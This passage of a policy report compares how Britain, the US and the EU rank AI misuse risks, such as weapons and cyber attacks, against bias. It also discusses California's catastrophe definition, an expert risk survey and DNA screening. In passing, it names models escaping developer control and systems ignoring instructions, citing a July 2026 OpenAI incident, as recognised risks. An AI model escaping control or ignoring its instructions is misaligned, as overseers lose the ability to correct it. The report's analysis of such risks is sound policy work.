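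AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. One found that an ordinary user could reach other people's work and data by combining five steps, and it used less than £150 worth of tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

The British government has also tried leading models in its own cyber defence. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) notes that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding. Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview.

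How much defenders gain depends partly on whether attackers find the same weaknesses. Suppose a network has 20 weaknesses and a model finds each one 90 per cent of the time. The owner runs the model once and fixes everything it finds, which leaves two weaknesses on average. If an attacker's model misses the same ones, the network is safe from it. If the attacker's model instead has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each remaining weakness, the attacker has an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one. A newer model would also probably find something the owner missed, so defenders have to keep searching as models improve.

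Finding a flaw may cost £150, but somebody must also write the fix, check that it doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine. Haigh advised organisations to do this within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect old internet-exposed systems that they can't update. A hospital that depends on such a system may have no quick way to follow that advice, even if its model is good at finding flaws.

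## February 2025 to late 2026: governments and codes choose what to put first

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Within five months, officials in the United States and the drafters of a European code had also made bias a lower priority in their work on the most capable models. All three acted before anyone had published a laboratory trial of how much such models help a novice.

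### Britain narrows its institute's work

Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister in 2023, gave it a much wider remit. He wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had looked at whether AI in transport or emergency services could reinforce social biases, and had invited grant applications on such subjects.

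Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, explained the change in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that AI systems had made clear progress over 18 months in the abilities most relevant to national security, and that the public expected such an institute to work on serious risks. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Other parts of his department would deal with bias. They ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and a programme to help organisations adopt AI responsibly.

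Kyle (2025) also claimed in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, made a similar claim in Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. These claims are hard to reconcile with Sunak's remit and the invitation for grant applications. More accurately, security had always been the larger part of the work, and the government was now dropping a smaller part.

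Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the remit. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with such harms. Meyer asked the government about this and had received no answer when he published. Kyle partly answered in his letter ten days later. He named two programmes that support remedies and responsible adoption, but he did not say that either would test new models for bias.

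Meyer saw the change as part of a British strategy of following President Trump's administration. Britain and the United States had both refused that week to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris. But the two governments gave different reasons for moving away from work on bias.

### The United States disputes what bias is

In January 2025 Trump signed an order on AI that opposed "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas". In early March the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the American AI Safety Institute, sent its research partners a revised agreement. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that the earlier agreement had encouraged partners to find and correct discriminatory behaviour related to gender, race, age or economic inequality. The revised agreement removed "AI fairness" from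 their objectives, in line with the administration's wish to reduce ideological bias.

This argument differed from Amodei's. He accepted that bias does harm but ranked it below mass casualties. The administration disputed what researchers had been calling bias, and thought some attempts to correct it introduced a political slant. The revised agreement also dropped the term "AI safety", which suggests that catastrophic misuse was not the administration's main concern. A laboratory trial that found large uplift would strengthen Amodei's case but would have no bearing on the dispute over bias.

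The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo preferred White names and that most later models had the opposite preference. Fairness researchers could cite the first result, and the administration could cite the second as a sign that efforts to improve models had gone too far. The same test detects both preferences, and people with very different politics can agree that identical CVs should get the same answer. Discouraging fairness research therefore makes it harder to find some of the bias the administration itself objects to.

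Work on bias remained in NIST's plans. In 2026 the agency relaunched its consortium of outside partners with six task groups. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, one group covers bias and the limitations of generative tools, and another covers chemical and biological security. NIST had published no record of the consortium's earlier meetings or achievements, so the list of groups is weak evidence of how much work anyone is doing on either subject.

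### Four compulsory risks in the European Code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". These developers must assess and reduce the risks, and a Code of Practice explains in detail how. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The third draft, in March 2025, required assessment of only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, point out that the draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one. That list also included privacy, child sexual abuse material, major accidents and threats to democratic processes. Caroli had helped write the Act, and the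 other two belonged to the group of nearly 1,000 people working on the Code.

The drafters relied on the phrase "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights group CDT, explains that they counted a risk as systemic only if it resulted from such capabilities. They were in effect asking about the marginal risk of the most advanced models. Help with a biological weapon fits this reading because a weak model could not give much, but bias fits less well because weak models are biased too.

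The Act's lead negotiators objected in a public letter to the European Commission. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, they argued that a risk can also be systemic because very large numbers of people use a model. The Act's explanatory text supports this view, since it lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. Black applicants would lose a hundred times as many interviews if a model with GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap screened 100 million of their applications instead of a million, even though the model's capabilities would be the same.

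CDT also disputed the assumption that bias is unrelated to capability. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against people who used it. The hiring audit found a different pattern for names, so bias may grow with capability in some respects and shrink or reverse in others. Developers could find out by testing each new model, but they don't have to if bias is only on an optional list.

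The drafters also argued that other laws deal with discrimination better. CDT replied that these laws leave gaps. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software, but the supplier of such a system has to reduce only the risks it can reasonably address through its own design or technical information. If the bias comes from a model that another company developed, the supplier may be unable to remove it. The Digital Services Act requires companies to assess risks to fundamental rights only if they run an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

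These criticisms are specific, and anyone can check them against the laws. But they are not fully independent of the earlier ones, because Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European branch.

Commercial pressure may also have shortened the compulsory list. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop on the Code spoke of reducing demands on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. Such pressure would not explain why weapons and cyber offence stayed on the list but discrimination did not.

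The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, kept the same four compulsory risks. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that signatories must also look for other systemic risks through a structured process, using research, incident records and information from regulators. Discrimination can therefore count as a systemic risk of a model, but the Code leaves much of that judgement to the developer.

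Signatories to the Code can also omit the public summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. They don't have to meet the Code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, so each stronger open-weight release will exempt more models from those requirements.

### What counts as a catastrophe in law

Two American states have written a ranking of harms into law. California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It counts only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a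 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyber attack or certain serious crimes.

New York's legislature set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries in its RAISE Act. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

Biased hiring can't meet such a definition, however many people it affects. Suppose one interview in ten leads to a job paying $50,000 a year. If a model with GPT-3.5-turbo's gap screened ten million applications from people with Black names, those applicants would lose about $1 billion in wages in the first year. But the losses would come from millions of separate decisions, nobody's property would be damaged, and other applicants would earn most of the money instead.

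California also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Because other models don't count as sources, a developer can't excuse dangerous answers by saying that a competitor's chatbot gives them too, and the baseline of what counts as already available doesn't rise automatically with each new release.

US discrimination law has no minimum number of victims. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a single applicant can sue an employer for rejecting her because of her race or sex. Applicants can also challenge a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group far more often than another, unless the employer can justify it. The law also covers decisions made with software. But courts usually act after the harm, and only if somebody has noticed the bias. Federal agencies can investigate on applicants' behalf,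 although in April 2025 Trump ordered them to give low priority to cases about neutral-looking practices.

The European rules for high-risk systems would help with this problem by requiring suppliers of hiring software to examine their data for bias before selling the software. The EU has postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027, so applicants will have to wait longer for the protection. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so developers have to assess weapons risks 28 months before suppliers of hiring software must meet the high-risk rules. Delays in writing technical standards contributed to the postponement, so it doesn't show that legislators thought bias less important.

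### How 272 experts ranked the risks

The largest recent comparison of AI risks broadly supports putting misuse first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 risks between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. 214 experts completed all three rounds.

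For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this first assuming no further precautions and then assuming practical, cost-effective ones. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

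| Most severe risks | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no further precautions | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

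Discrimination did not reach the top five, nor did it when every expert named the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyber attacks came first on that question, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts. Even assuming practical precautions were taken, experts gave every risk on the list, including discrimination, more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

The study's choice of categories may have affected the ranking. It combined cyber attacks, weapons and mass harm in one category but divided discrimination and toxic content among three. Experts worried about unfair AI might therefore have split their choices among the three, while those worried about deliberate attacks could all choose the same one. The study also can't show whether biology or cyber offence accounts for the combined category's high rating.

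The 21 per cent figure also does not mean a one in five chance of a mass-casualty attack, because a series of cyber attacks that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already did more damage than that each year. The median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues put the chance that people would cause a very damaging disease outbreak in 2028 at 0.2 per cent. The two questions differ in many ways, but the gap is a reason not to apply the higher figure to biology.

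Different groups of experts, ranging from 34 to 163 people, also rated the severity of each risk, and specialists in a danger may be especially worried about it. The average scores of the top five differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, so their exact order means little. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with good forecasting records do.

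The study didn't estimate how much a given amount of work would reduce each risk, or what the precautions would cost. But its figures suggest that experts expected precautions to help a good deal with misuse, since the estimated chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyber attacks fell by nine percentage points. Part of that drop may be because the estimate started high and had further to fall.

### New money and rules for biology

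In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million in government funding. According to the official announcement, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million more, largely in computing power and credits for their own models. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. These would help against a natural epidemic as well as an attack, so the case for the lab doesn't depend on whether language models give novices much uplift.

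Hindustan Times reports that it is part of a £165 million national programme. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) adds that the AI Security Institute received a further 120 million and that another 130 million would go towards using AI to find cyber weaknesses in important systems. The article gives these sums in euros, but its dollar conversion fits pounds.

The United States acted on a different part of the problem, the supply of synthetic DNA. Laboratories can order it from commercial suppliers, and screening means checking both the order and the customer before shipping. For years, screening was mostly voluntary. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the move towards rules to bipartisan support on national security grounds, industry support, and incidents that raised biosecurity concerns.

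On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new DNA screening policy, 15 months after its own deadline. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the requirements. Researchers who receive federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

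Screening can reduce the risk before anyone settles how much language models help attackers. If a model makes attackers one and a half times as likely to succeed, and screening stops nine in ten of them, the total risk would be 15 per cent of what it was with neither the model nor the screening. This assumes that attackers whose orders are refused have no other route, which is too optimistic. Still, screening addresses how attackers get materials, an obstacle that Peppin and colleagues thought researchers had neglected.

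The policy is tied to federal funding, so it does not bind privately funded laboratories and companies. NTI wants Congress to pass a law that covers every supplier. A Senate bill from January 2026 would direct the commerce secretary to require screening, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, and the House has a similar bill. Hindustan Times reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a letter in favour of a universal requirement. They have an interest in a safeguard that other companies would operate, but major American DNA suppliers have also endorsed such legislation, according to NTI. Those suppliers already compete with firms that spend less on screening.

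Hopkins suggests that American rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. No comparable mechanism exists for bias in hiring software, although the European high-risk rules might have a similar effect once they apply.

### Who deals with bias now

Kyle defended the British decision by saying that other bodies would deal with bias. There is a good argument for this arrangement. Whether a biased answer deprives somebody of a job depends on how an employer uses the model. A regulator that knows employment law is well placed to examine that, while the AI Security Institute's experts in weapons and hacking may have no particular skill at it.

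But the other bodies have little money for the work. In February 2026 the chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that a lack of resources was the greatest hurdle in regulating AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that the commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounted to a 35 per cent cut. The government's contribution to the Biosecurity Lab would cover the commission's whole budget for nearly six years. The comparison is rough because the lab's money may have to last several years and other regulators also work on discrimination.

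Regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Equality Act already covers most discrimination by AI. But their powers apply only once a system is in use, and they can't refuse approval to a new one. The committee concluded in its report of 14 September 2026 that this was not enough. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, notes that developers cooperate with the AI Security Institute voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power. Britain therefore has no public body with both the job of testing new models for bias before release and the power to require such tests.

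The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new law with stricter duties for riskier systems, and a single AI regulator to enforce it. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists discrimination, privacy and the right to an effective remedy as the report's three main areas of risk. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the committee also considered more extreme dangers, including systems that ignore instructions, and cited the OpenAI incident of July 2026. Its proposed prohibitions would also cover developing very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence, with the details to be decided after a public consultation.

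Regulators had told the committee they preferred a body that coordinated their work to a single powerful regulator. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, similarly object that one organisation might lack the specialist knowledge to oversee uses as different as health care and legal services. The concern is reasonable, but a central body could test models before release and leave existing regulators to deal with how employers and hospitals use them.

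So far, British ministers have moved responsibility for bias to other bodies without giving them comparable resources, which in practice makes bias a lower priority. In the EU, the Code leaves most of the work on bias to companies further down the supply chain, whose main duties have not yet taken effect. American applicants can still sue over bias, but the federal government has become less willing to help them.

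The British government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November 2026. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government made no commitments by the deadline.
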